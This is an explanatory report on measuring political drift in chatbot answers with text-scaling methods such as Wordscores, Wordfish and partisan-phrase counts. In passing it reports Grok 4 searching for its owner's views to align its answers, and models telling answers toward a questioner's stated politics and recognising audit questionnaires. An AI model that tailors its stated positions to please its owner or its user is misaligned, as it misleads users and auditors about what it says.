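# Measuring Ideological Drift in AI Model Outputs with Text-Scaling Methods from Political Science

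## Stance, topic, style and drift in text from language models

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes a continuation of the text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on these models, and people ask them about taxes, immigration and abortion. Companies often change their chatbots, which may also shift the political positions in the answers. Governments now care about such shifts. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that bars US federal agencies from buying AI systems that put ideological agendas ahead of accuracy.

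Long before chatbots, political scientists wanted to place party manifestos, speeches and newspapers on a line from left to right, but there were too many to read. So they built statistical methods, called scaling, that estimate a text's position from its words. Applying scaling to a chatbot's answers from different months might reveal ideological drift, which is a change, over time or between versions, in the stances a model expresses in answer to the same questions. But answers also change in topic and style, and researchers using a method based on words may mistake these changes for a change in stance.

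### One answer, rewritten three ways

Take the question "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" and a short answer to it. Each rewriting below changes one thing.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The government should raise the minimum wage. Low-paid workers would find it easier to pay their rent. |
| New stance | The government should not raise the minimum wage. Low-paid workers would find it harder to pay their rent. |
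| New topic | The government should raise the minimum wage. Government spending on food aid would fall. |
| New style | Good question! On balance, yes: the government should raise the minimum wage, since people in low-paid work would then find it easier to pay their rent. |

Stance is the side a text takes on a stated question. Topic is what a text is about, whichever side it takes. The third version changes the topic because it still supports the increase, but its reason is about public budgets instead of rent. Style is how a text is written: its length, hedging, formatting and any word choice that doesn't express a position.

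Stance is also different from emotional tone, which researchers call sentiment. *Stance detection* (Burnham 2024) defines stance as how someone would answer a proposition. Its example is "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful in tone but opposed to Trump. Burnham also found that readers need a clear target to judge stance. Human coders disagreed about the stance toward Trump in 19 percent of texts that mentioned him by name and 34 percent of texts that did not.

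These categories are harder to separate in practice than in the table. A writer who always discusses the minimum wage in terms of public budgets may be making a political choice. In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore measure a model's stance on each topic separately from its framing, meaning which details it selects and how it words them. They found that models on the same side of an issue still emphasized different details. Framing is worth studying, but a change in framing alone does not mean that a model's stance has changed.

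Slant means how closely a text's language resembles that of one party rather than another. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) compared AI text with speeches in the US Congress, where Democrats disproportionately used phrases such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and Republicans disproportionately used phrases such as "illegal immigrants" and "government spending". Scored on those four phrases, the answers for and against the increase in the table above get the same score, because each contains "minimum wage" once. The new-topic answer looks more Republican than the original, though it takes the same side.

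### The quantity to measure

Suppose a researcher puts a fixed set of questions to two versions of a model, many times each, and scores every answer from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Averaging the repeated answers gives one score per question per version. Drift is then

D = (1/Q) × Σ (new score − old score),

where Q is the number of questions and the sum runs over all of them. The separate differences matter as well as the average, since a move left on immigration and an equal move right on taxes would cancel out.

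Using a fixed set of questions separates drift from changes in what users ask. Suppose a model's answers average −0.6 on climate policy and −0.1 on immigration. If half of its users' questions concern each topic, the overall average is −0.35. If a heatwave raises climate's share of the questions to 80 percent, the average falls to −0.50. This composition effect makes the model appear to have moved left, even though none of its answers have changed.

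The wording of the questions has to stay fixed too. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models matched pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven models with publicly available weights, and in 4.2 percent for the three closed commercial models. Rewording the questions between two measurements could easily produce apparent drift of this kind.

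Measuring drift requires the same scale at both times but no neutral point, which is one advantage over the more common question of whether a model is biased. Bias usually means distance from neutrality, and *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that nobody has a good definition of political neutrality.

A drift study can observe only the stance a model expresses under stated conditions, and it need not claim that the model has beliefs. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, deliberately wrote of opinions "manifested in" models because the answers they collected varied far more with small changes of wording than human answers do. The models they tested gave the same answer on some propositions however the question was worded, but their answers on others were more like draws from a range of possible opinions.

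### What can change in a deployed model

The most obvious change is a new model version, an identifiable release or snapshot that the provider has trained differently. But the model is only part of the system a user interacts with.

Providers place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of each conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company periodically updates these instructions in its Claude apps, but that the updates do not apply to the API, the interface through which other programs reach the model. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) notes that the model Haiku 4.5 received its first published prompt in October 2025 and a revised one in January 2026. An app can therefore change while the model's name stays the same, and a researcher who tests only through the API would miss the change.

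Some of these instructions concern politics directly. In *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic tells the model to be cautious about sharing opinions on contested political topics and lets it decline to give a yes-or-no answer on a complex issue. In July 2025, xAI told its chatbot Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that changing the system prompt can alter behavior quickly, without a full model update.

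Serving settings are the choices a provider makes when it runs a model. They include temperature, which controls how much chance affects the selection of each word, and quantization, which stores the model's internal numbers less precisely to save memory and computation. There is less evidence about the effects of these settings. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that scores on the test were possibly robust to generation settings, while prompt changes and further training shifted them significantly.

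Web search brings in material that changes daily, and how a model searches can affect its answers as much as what it finds. In one episode, according to an xAI explanation quoted by Willison (2025), Grok 4 responded to users who asked "What do you think?" by searching for what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, had said on the subject, to align its answer with the company.

A model can pick up a user's politics from its memory of earlier conversations. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put short user biographies before the questions, though they did not test memory itself. Answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model. An account with months of remembered political conversation is therefore poorly suited to detecting drift.

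Finally, answers vary at random. In the same experiments, one model, Qwen 3.6 27B, gave contradictory answers across five repetitions in up to 17 percent of multiple-choice cases. The other nine models did so in at most 8.7 percent, and free-text answers varied more. Random variation is not drift, and researchers can estimate its size by repeating the questions. The other changes can all produce drift in the product even when the underlying model has stayed the same, so a study should state whether it measures drift in the product or in the model.

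### From words to a left–right position

Political scientists treat the left–right line as a latent dimension, meaning that they can't observe a position on it directly and instead infer it from things that tend to go together. Voters who want higher taxes on the rich, for example, often also want stricter environmental rules, and one number can summarize much of that pattern. Scaling applies the same idea to language. If position influences word choice, word choice contains information about position. Zaghouani (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, adds that the inference depends heavily on which texts the researcher collects and uses as references.

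The classical methods, such as Wordscores and Wordfish, start from a table with a row for each text and a column for each word. Here is part of the table for the four answers above.

| Version | not | easier | harder | rent | spending | question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New stance | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New topic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New style | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

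Researchers call this representation a bag of words because it keeps word counts but not word order. "Taxes should rise and spending should fall" and "Spending should rise and taxes should fall" therefore have identical rows.

In the full table for these answers, the answer with a new stance differs from the original in 3 word counts, the one with a new style in 11 and the one with a new topic in 15. Researchers also often delete very common words before they count, and standard lists of such words often include "not". Stance is clearer in the word counts of long texts by real politicians, because people on opposite sides tend to differ in vocabulary throughout. It is much less certain that two versions of one chatbot would differ in this way.

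### Why researchers turned from political tests to open-ended text

Giving the model a political quiz is an easier way to get a number. Many researchers have used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four options, ranging from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" with no neutral choice, and receive a position on an economic axis and a social one.

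Röttger and colleagues tested how well this works on ten models available in early 2024. When they presented the options without insisting on a choice, four of the models never chose one, and even the most compliant model didn't choose one for about a quarter of the propositions. The researchers read a sample of 100 such replies and found arguments for both sides in 63. Most earlier studies had dealt with this by ordering the model to pick an option, so they measured a position it would not have expressed by default.

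Small changes in wording also affected the scores. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" each proposition, moved its economic score from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. Differences this large exceeded the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model to write freely, for instance in a blog post, and to take a clear side. GPT-3.5's usual answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 of the 62 propositions, and the Mistral model's did so on 23. No usual answer changed in the opposite direction, which suggests that the multiple-choice results reflected a tendency to agree with any proposition as much as they reflected politics.

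 The models may simply have tended to agree with whatever statement the format put in front of them.

Newer models still show a gap between formats. In the 2026 experiments by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, multiple-choice and free-text scores for the seven open-weight models fell on the same side in 70.6 percent of matched cases. Adding a middle option does not obviously help, because a middle answer could mean moderate agreement or indecision, according to research on human respondents cited in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025).

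The format may also reveal that the model is being tested. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models to describe who was probably asking the survey questions, and 94 percent of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democratic than to Republican opinion fell from 70–77 percent to 14–43 percent, depending on the model.

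Some researchers still defend questionnaires. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) used the Political Compass Test because it gives a consistent basis for comparing millions of responses, which would be too expensive with free text. Free-text answers can also be unstable. In the open-ended part of the 2024 study, changing the writing task reversed the answer on 13 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral. The main advantage of free text is that it resembles what people ask chatbots to write, but a person or an automated method must then convert it into a number.

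### What it means for a measure to be valid

The weakest check on such a method is face validity, or whether the measure looks right to people who know the subject. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used this check on pairs of loaded terms proposed by a language model, reading through them to see whether each term belonged to the side it was supposed to represent. This catches obvious errors, but a plausible list of words can still measure the wrong thing.

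A stronger check compares the measure with an outside criterion. Rozado counted partisan phrases in a million articles from 48 news outlets and compared the results with AllSides' ratings of the outlets' bias. The correlation was 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the phrases separate left-leaning from right-leaning outlets, but only indirect evidence about AI text. It also does not test whether the method can track changes in a single source over time.

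One way to validate a score is to check whether it predicts behavior elsewhere. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss political questionnaire and also had them vote on actual referendum proposals. Questionnaires usually find that models lean left, but on the referendums these models sided most with centrist parties. Two models voted no on 83 to 94 percent of proposals, both progressive and conservative, which looks more like aversion to change than a left–right position.

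All of this bears on construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* illustrates the problem. It reports about 3,000 tests of several models after further training, some on political text and some on non-political text. The kind of text made no significant difference to the scores, which is hard to explain if the test measures political position.

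Errors that change between measurements matter most for drift. If a method places every answer 0.2 too far left, the difference between two measurements will still be right because the errors cancel. But suppose a method scores hedged writing as more centrist than blunt writing. If a new version of a model hedges more, the method will show a move to the center even if the model takes the same side on every question as before.

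## How scaling models turn word counts into political positions

Whether a scaling method makes errors of this kind depends on how it converts word counts into a position. The best-known method, Wordscores, is simple enough to work through by hand.

Wordscores, the method described in Laver, Benoit and Garry's *Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data* (2003), needs two sets of texts. The researcher takes the positions of the reference texts as known, often because experts have already placed the parties that wrote them. The researcher then uses these to place the target texts, which the paper calls "virgin" texts. In the paper's main illustration, the references are the 1992 British Labour, Liberal Democrat and Conservative manifestos, and the targets are the same parties' 1997 manifestos. The method ignores what words mean, which Laver and colleagues counted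 as a strength because it lets researchers score texts in languages they can't read.

### Wordscores step by step

Suppose a left-wing reference text has a position of −1 and a right-wing one +1. Per 1,000 words, the left-wing text uses "border" 10 times and "wage" 30 times, while the right-wing text uses "border" 30 times and "wage" 10 times.

Wordscores first turns these frequencies into probabilities. If a reader knows only that a word is "border", which text did it probably come from? The probability of reference text r, given word w, is

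P(r | w) = F(w, r) / Σ F(w, r),

where F(w, r) is the word's relative frequency in text r and the sum runs over all the reference texts. For "border", the probability is 10/40 = 0.25 for the left-wing text and 30/40 = 0.75 for the right-wing text.

The word's score is the average position of the reference texts, weighted by these probabilities:

S(w) = Σ P(r | w) × A(r),

where A(r) is the position that the researcher assigned to text r. "Border" therefore scores 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × (+1) = +0.5.

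| Word | Left text (−1), per 1,000 words | Right text (+1), per 1,000 words | P(left) | P(right) | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| border | 10 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.5 |
| wage | 30 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

A word that appears in only one reference text takes that text's position. A word that both texts use equally often scores 0, the average of the two texts' positions.

The raw score of a target text is the average score of its words, weighted by how often the text uses each one. For example, suppose "border" scores +0.5, "wage" scores −0.5, and no other words are counted. If a chatbot's answers use the two words equally often, their raw score is 0. If a new version uses "border" three times for every "wage", the raw score is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × (−0.5) = +0.25.

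The chatbot appears to have moved right by 0.25, but it may have argued for open borders and a higher minimum wage in both versions. The only certain change is that it now talks more about borders. The move is also larger than it looks, because the reference texts themselves score only −0.25 and +0.25 on the same two words. The new version therefore has the same raw score as the right-wing reference.

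A standard error doesn't protect against this mistake. Laver and colleagues treat each scored word as a separate prediction of the text's position, so the standard error shrinks when there are more predictions or they agree more closely. If each version's answers contained 40 of these words, the difference of 0.25 would be about 2.4 times its standard error, enough to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Passing the test would show that the mix of words probably changed, but it wouldn't show why it changed.

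### The dispute over rescaling

Raw scores are hard to read because they bunch together. Most words in any text are words like "the" and "of", which all the reference texts use at similar rates, so they score near the middle. Suppose "border" and "wage" make up 40 of every 1,000 words in the example and the references use the other 960 equally often. The two references' raw scores then shrink from −0.25 and +0.25 to −0.01 and +0.01, even though the researcher placed them at −1 and +1.

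Laver and colleagues proposed stretching the target scores until they are as spread out as the assigned positions of the references:

rescaled score = (raw score − mean) × (SD of references / SD of targets) + mean,

where the mean is that of the targets' raw scores and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread.

This formula works badly for comparing two versions of a chatbot because, with references at −1 and +1, it turns any nonzero gap between their raw scores into a gap of 2. The standard deviation of two numbers is their gap divided by √2, so for a raw gap of g it is g/√2 for the targets and √2 for the references. The formula therefore multiplies g by 2/g. Raw scores of 0 and 0.25 become −0.875 and +1.125, and raw scores of 0 and 0.001 become −0.9995 and +1.0005. In both cases the chatbot seems to have moved right by the full distance between the left-wing and right-wing references.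 If the raw gap is exactly zero, the formula gives no answer because it divides by zero.

Adding a third version with a raw score of −0.25 changes the result again. The rescaled gap between the versions with raw scores of 0 and 0.25 falls from 2 to 1.41, even though their text is unchanged.

Martin and Vanberg (2008), in *A Robust Transformation Procedure for Interpreting Political Text*, objected to this dependence on which texts the researcher happens to score. They also showed that the formula distorts the scale, which makes comparisons between texts difficult. Their alternative uses the two reference texts as anchors:

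rescaled score = A(left) + (raw score − S(left)) × (A(right) − A(left)) / (S(right) − S(left)),

where A is a reference text's assigned position and S is its raw score. The references return exactly to −1 and +1, and every other text keeps its relative distance from them. A raw difference half as large gives a rescaled difference half as large, and adding a third version changes nothing. For measuring drift this is clearly the better formula. But it can't repair a misleading raw score. In the border and wage example, it moves the chatbot from 0 to +1, the position of the right-wing reference, because of a change of topic.

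In *Compared to What?*, Benoit and Laver (2007) welcomed the new formula and accepted that it avoids both problems. They added that the choice of rescaling is a matter of research design, separate from the validity of the raw scores. The 2003 paper had already made this point and advised researchers always to report the raw scores.

Martin and Vanberg, in *Reply to Benoit and Laver*, agreed about raw scores but rejected the original formula's assumption that the targets are as spread out as the references. Parties can moderate or polarize between elections, which changes the spread. The same could happen to chatbots. If several companies trained their models to give more balanced answers, the original formula would spread the models' scores back out.

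The British manifestos show how much the choice can matter. Higher raw scores are further right.

| Party | Raw score, 1992 manifesto | Raw score, 1997 manifesto |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 9.51 | 10.40 |
| Liberal Democrats | 9.98 | 10.22 |
| Conservatives | 11.28 | 10.74 |

The Liberal Democrats moved right, toward the center, on the raw scores and on Martin and Vanberg's rescaling, but left on the original rescaling. Martin and Vanberg acknowledged that expert surveys also found a move to the left, but replied that the raw scores still moved right. That is a fair defense of their formula, but the raw scores that Wordscores produced may have been wrong.

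The newer formula depends on the reference texts instead. In an artificial example from Benoit and Laver, adding more of a word that both references already shared increased one target text's distance beyond the left-hand reference from 1.375 to 3.25 times the distance between the references. Martin and Vanberg replied that the formula correctly reflected the raw scores. Wordscores gives shared words a moderate score, so a text with few of them looks extreme. Martin and Vanberg suggested removing words that don't distinguish the references.

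This is a practical problem for chatbots because updates often change how wordy they are. For example, a version whose answers contain 30 uses of "border", 10 of "wage" and 960 shared words has a rescaled score of +1. If the next version keeps all 40 political words but cuts the shared words to 460, its score doubles to +2 because it is more concise. That places it twice as far from the center as the right-wing reference.

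Bruinsma and Gemenis (2017) point out in *Validating Wordscores* that when researchers use more than two reference texts, the newer formula can return only the two anchors to their assigned positions, and the others end up somewhat out of place.

### The assumptions behind Wordscores

The 2003 paper presented Wordscores as a procedure, without a statistical model of how political authors choose words, so it was unclear when the procedure should work. Lowe supplied the missing theory in *Understanding Wordscores* (2008) by showing that Wordscores approximates an older technique called correspondence analysis, which itself approximates an ideal point model. In an ideal point model, each word has its own point on the line and appears more often in texts closer to that point.

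Correspondence analysis can start from a guess at the texts' positions. It averages the texts' positions to place the words, averages the words' positions to place the texts, and repeats until the positions stop changing. Wordscores does only one round. Lowe (2012), in *Everything you always wanted to know about text scaling*, applied both methods to an artificial example from the 2003 Wordscores paper, in which the target text's true position was −0.45. Wordscores gave −0.448, and eight more rounds gave −0.450. The error is tiny because each word's use in the example rises and falls smoothly along the scale.

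Bruinsma and Gemenis list six conditions that Lowe says Wordscores must meet to give unbiased estimates. Roughly, the texts and the words must both be spread evenly along the line, and each set must extend past the other at both ends, which is impossible with a finite amount of text. All words must also be equally informative and equally likely to appear. This never holds in real text, because a few words make up much of any text and many words carry no political information. Lowe concluded that some bias is inevitable. Deleting very common and very rare words reduces it.

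*Scaling Text with the Class Affinity Model* (2017) shows how much common words can influence a score. It analyzes 55 speeches from a 1991 confidence debate in the Dáil, the lower house of the Irish parliament, using the speeches of the government and opposition leaders as references. The leaders happened to use "the" and "and" at slightly different rates, so deleting "the" from a speech typically moved its estimated position by 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, about four times as much as deleting "social" did. The final analysis therefore excludes function words such as these, as well as words that occurred only once in the leaders' speeches, leaving 1,321 of the debate's 9,731 different words.

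The same cleaning would remove less of a chatbot's style. Lists of function words don't include "overview", "nuanced" or "perspectives", and a new version of the chatbot might use any of these more often on every topic.

*Scaling Text with the Class Affinity Model* also gives Wordscores a clearer interpretation. Its model assumes that a speaker switches between two modes, choosing words like one side's leaders or like the other's. The speaker's position depends on the share of words from each mode. For texts near the middle, Wordscores with Martin and Vanberg's rescaling gives almost the same result. A score of +0.2 then means that about 60 percent of the text's words come from the right-wing mode and 40 percent from the left-wing one, so the score measures how far the text's wording leans to one side rather than which positions it endorses.

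When a program is trained to tell left-wing from right-wing texts, its confidence can be a misleading measure of a text's position. Perry and Benoit (2022) tried this measure in *A Better Wordscores*, using a standard classifier on the Irish speeches. The classifier was almost completely certain about most of them, and it gave longer speeches more extreme scores because it counted every extra word as more evidence. On this measure, a chatbot could seem to become more partisan just by writing longer answers.

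More basically, scaling models assume that authors take positions through relative emphasis, giving more of their words to some things than to others, as Lowe argues they do. This is reasonable for manifestos, because a party decides how many pages to spend on immigration and how many on wages, and readers can infer something about its priorities from that choice. But a chatbot's users choose most of the topics, so emphasis contains much less information about the model, and a method that treats emphasis as position will partly measure the users.

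### Choosing the reference texts

Wordscores scores texts relative to a set of reference texts, so a poor choice of references can ruin a study. Laver and colleagues give the example of a researcher who scores parliamentary speeches using cookery books as references. They advise choosing references that span the whole scale, contain as many different words as possible, and use the same vocabulary in the same context as the texts being scored.

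The last of these is difficult for chatbots. Even manifestos and parliamentary speeches differed so much in vocabulary that Laver and colleagues refused to use one to score the other. A chatbot's answer is usually a short explanation addressed to one person, and politicians write few texts like that. When the genres differ, words that have nothing to do with politics can affect the result. Suppose the left-wing reference is a cautious policy paper, the right-wing reference is a campaign speech, and the paper uses "however" three times as often. "However" then scores −0.5, the same as "wage", and a chatbot that starts to hedge more will appear to move left.

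Scaling models give less certain estimates for short texts. The British manifestos contain between 10,000 and 30,000 words each, while a chatbot's answer to a single question may be only a few hundred words long. Researchers can pool many answers, but pooled answers differ in topic.

It also matters when the reference texts were written. The 2003 paper assumes that words keep roughly the same political meaning from one election to the next, and acknowledges that this is not entirely true but treats it as close enough over a few years. Evidence from a related kind of data suggests that the assumption is less safe over longer periods. König, Marbach and Osnabrügge (2013) estimated party positions across countries and decades and found that ignoring differences between countries and periods risks serious, systematic bias in about two thirds of their data.

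Updating the reference texts can make an unchanged text appear to drift. In the earlier example, answers that use "border" three times for every "wage" scored +0.25. A few years later, the left-wing party also talks about the border often, and new references from both sides use the word 20 times per 1,000 words, so "border" now scores 0. If "wage" still scores −0.5, the same saved answers score −0.125. This apparent shift of 0.375 to the left comes entirely from the change in the parties' language.

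Keeping the references fixed avoids this, and scoring the same saved answers with old and new references shows how large the effect is. But fixed references go out of date, because a newer model may use words that they don't contain, and those words have no score. Bruinsma and Gemenis found that the 2003 Wordscores paper divides by all the words in the target text, while the software divides only by those that also occur in the references. They saw no particular problem for the method in this, but it can matter when measuring drift. On a scale centered on 0, the paper's rule moves a text toward the center as its share of unfamiliar words grows. If half the words in an answer were new, its raw score would fall from +0.25 to +0.125.

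### Wordfish, which needs no reference texts

Wordfish removes the problem of choosing references by not using any. Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time-Series Party Positions from Texts*, designed it for tracking parties over time, which existing methods did not do reliably, and applied it to German parties from 1990 to 2005. It assumes that the number of times word j appears in text i follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an average of λ. The average depends on four quantities:

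log λ(i, j) = α(i) + ψ(j) + β(j) × θ(i).

- α(i) accounts for the length of the text. Long texts contain more of every word.
- ψ(j) accounts for how common the word is in general. It is high for "the" and low for "tariff".
- β(j) is the word's weight, meaning how strongly its use depends on position. It is close to zero for a word that texts at both ends use equally.
- θ(i) is the position of the text, which is what the researcher wants to know.

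The earlier example fits this equation if α is 0, "border" has a ψ of 2.85 and a β of 0.55, and "wage" has the same ψ and a β of −0.55. The expected count of "border" is then about 10 in a text at −1 and 30 in a text at +1. In practice the researcher knows only the counts, and a computer estimates everything else. It holds the text quantities fixed while it estimates the word quantities, then does the reverse, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

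Reversing the sign of every β and every θ leaves all the predicted counts the same, so the researcher has to decide which end of the line to call right. The data also don't determine the line's length, so Wordfish requires the positions to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With only two texts, this requirement alone places them at equal distances on either side of 0, however similar they are. Comparing two pooled sets of answers, one for each version of a chatbot, therefore has the same problem as the original rescaling of Wordscores.

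A more serious problem is that the line may not run from left to right. Wordfish finds the single pattern that best explains why texts differ in their words, and the researcher has to work out afterward what the pattern is. Laver and colleagues warned in 2003 that such methods offer no objective way to choose between rival interpretations. In the Irish confidence debate, everyone was arguing about whether the government should survive, so the obvious result would be a line from government to opposition. But *Scaling Text with the Class Affinity Model* reports that Wordfish did not put the leaders of the two sides at the ends, and concludes that the main difference between the speeches was something else. The Wordfish positions still had a correlation of 0.82 with those based on the leaders' speeches, so a fairly high correlation can hide this kind of mismatch.

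The strongest pattern in chatbot answers could easily be topic, period or style. Answers about immigration differ from answers about taxes in far more words than left-wing answers differ from right-wing ones. If a model searches the web, its answers from one month share the names and events of that month. If a new version ends every answer with "key takeaways", a phrase the old version never used, Wordfish may put the old answers at one end of the scale and the new answers at the other, which would look exactly like ideological drift on a chart.

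Lowe, in *Package 'austin'*, a manual for software that runs both methods, calls their assumptions about language "heroic", including the assumption that a single dimension is enough. Riesch (2025), in *Wordkrill*, relaxes that assumption by extending Wordfish to several dimensions. Style could then have its own axis, but somebody still has to identify which axis is political. Lowe also suggests fixing the positions of more than two known texts and letting Wordfish estimate the rest. That gives the axis a meaning but makes the method depend on reference texts again.

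Scaling models can also count policy statements instead of words. Däubler and Benoit applied a variant of Wordfish to party manifestos that human coders had already divided into policy categories. Counts of policy statements are less sensitive to wording than word counts, but they still depend on how much an author says about each subject.

### Holding the topic constant

Political scientists encountered the problem of mixed topics when they tried to scale everything that legislators say. Lauderdale and Herzog (2014), in *Measuring Political Positions from Legislative Debate Texts on Heterogenous Topics*, observe that existing methods perform poorly unless the texts discuss the same issue in the same style. Their solution, later known as Wordshoal, uses the fact that parliaments organize speeches into debates.

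Wordshoal works in two stages. It first runs Wordfish separately on each debate, so that it compares speeches about fisheries only with other speeches about fisheries. This gives each legislator a position in every debate they took part in. A second model then estimates the general position for each legislator that best explains these debate positions. It gives each debate a weight, which can be negative if the debate's axis is reversed, or near zero if the debate divided legislators along unrelated lines.

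This controls for the topic of the debate, but it doesn't guarantee a left–right scale. *Measuring Political Positions from Legislative Speech* (Lauderdale and Herzog, 2016) applied the method to the Dáil and found that the main dimension ran from government to opposition, with ministers further out than other members.

*Text-based ideal points*, a method named in the title of *Text-Based Ideal Points* (2020), doesn't need texts that somebody has already sorted into debates. It estimates the topics and the positions together. The expected count of a word in a text is a sum over topics, and each topic contributes

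(attention to the topic) × (how common the word is in the topic) × exp(author's position × word's polarity in the topic).

A word's polarity is its political weight within one topic. If the polarity is zero, authors on both sides use the word equally often when they discuss that topic. In the border and wage example, the model could explain the extra uses of "border" as more attention to immigration, without changing the author's position. The position would depend on which words the author uses when discussing immigration. When applied to speeches from the 114th US Senate, the method largely separated the two parties without using party membership or votes.

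When a chatbot answers a fixed set of prompts, the researcher already knows what each answer is about and doesn't have to sort the text by topic. Each question can be treated as a debate and each model version as a legislator. The researcher scales answers to "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" only against other answers to that question, then combines the results across questions. *Party election programmes signalling policies and salience of specific policy domains* takes a similar approach to German manifestos. It divides them into policy areas by section title, runs Wordfish within each area, and uses section length as a separate measure of how much the party cares about that area.

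Scaling each question separately does not remove differences in style, and Wordshoal's second stage could amplify them. That stage picks out differences that recur across debates, and a chatbot's stylistic habits recur in its answers to every question. If a new version uses the phrase "key takeaways" on every topic, its general position may mostly reflect that phrase. The model in *Text-based ideal points* could produce a similar error because it would treat each version as an author.

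Reference texts for each question offer some protection, provided that the texts for and against share a style, because words that belong to the style then occur about equally often in both and score close to 0. The four short answers about the minimum wage near the start of this report can test this. If the original is set at −1 and the version with a new stance at +1, nearly all the information comes from the words "easier", "harder" and "not". With Martin and Vanberg's rescaling and the software's way of counting, the version with a new style scores −1.04, almost the same as the original, as it should. Under the 2003 paper's rule, it scores −0.64 because it contains ten words that neither reference uses.

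The version with a new topic does worse. It contains none of the three words and scores −0.33. Its stance is the same as the original's, but a researcher could easily read the score as a move toward the center. Asking the same question each time does not prevent this error, because a model can still give different reasons for the same stance.

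## How partisan phrases are used to measure slant

Wordscores and Wordfish count almost every word in a text, including many that have nothing to do with politics. Some economists who study the news media have instead counted only the phrases that one party uses much more often than the other. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) uses this approach to compare the language of 433 American daily newspapers with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress.

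The main example is the federal tax on the property of people who have died. Conservative opponents coined the name "death tax", and the Republican Party trained its members of Congress to say it. In 2005, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Newspapers differed in the same way. The Washington Post, which most people consider the more liberal of the capital's two main papers, used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while The Washington Times used "estate tax" 1.3 times as often.

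### From Congress to newspapers

Gentzkow and Shapiro started with the 2005 Congressional Record, the official transcript of speeches in Congress. They deleted very common words, reduced the rest to their stems so that "tax cut" and "tax cuts" became one phrase, and counted how often each party used every two- and three-word phrase. They then dropped phrases that newspapers almost never print, such as "yield the remainder of my time", and phrases that appear everywhere, such as "third quarter".

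To rank the remaining phrases, they used Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which is large when the parties' counts would be very surprising if both used the phrase at the same rate:

χ² = N × (R × d − D × r)² / [(R + D) × (R + r) × (D + d) × (r + d)].

R and D are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, r and d are the numbers of times they used all other phrases of the same length, and N is the sum of all four. The paper omits N, but this doesn't affect the ranking because N is the same for every phrase of a given length. Gentzkow and Shapiro kept the 500 two-word phrases and the 500 three-word phrases with the highest values.

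The next step gives each phrase a weight. For every member of Congress, the researchers calculated each phrase's share of that member's uses of all 1,000 phrases. As a measure of the member's ideology, they took the share of the vote that George W. Bush won in the member's district or state in 2004. They then fitted a straight line for each phrase:

phrase's share = a + b × y,

where y is Bush's share of the vote. The slope b is positive if members from more Republican places use the phrase more.

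For a newspaper, the phrase shares are known but y is not, so the last step works backward. The estimate is

ŷ = Σ b × (f − a) / Σ b²,

where f is the phrase's share in the newspaper and the sums run over all 1,000 phrases. Suppose there are only two phrases, and the line is 0.2 + 0.6y for "border security" and 0.8 − 0.6y for "minimum wage". If a newspaper uses "border security" 56 percent of the time and "minimum wage" 44 percent, then ŷ = (0.6 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.36) / 0.72 = 0.6. Its language resembles that of a member of Congress whose voters gave Bush 60 percent.

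Gentzkow and Shapiro note that their index compares newspapers with one another, not with a standard of unbiased reporting, so a score of 50 percent is not neutral. For measuring drift, the index has an advantage over Wordscores with anchored rescaling because it depends on the mix of partisan phrases and not on how much other text surrounds them. With anchored rescaling, a chatbot could double its score by being more concise.

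But the method needs a lot of text. The average newspaper used the 1,000 phrases more than 13,000 times in 2005, whereas a single chatbot answer might contain one or none. Even for members of Congress, the estimates correlated at only 0.61 with the ideology measure. Squaring this gives 37 percent, so Gentzkow and Shapiro suggest that about 63 percent of the variation in newspaper slant is probably noise. The newspaper estimates correlated at 0.40 with readers' ratings, although most papers had few ratings and the readers were also judging the opinion pages.

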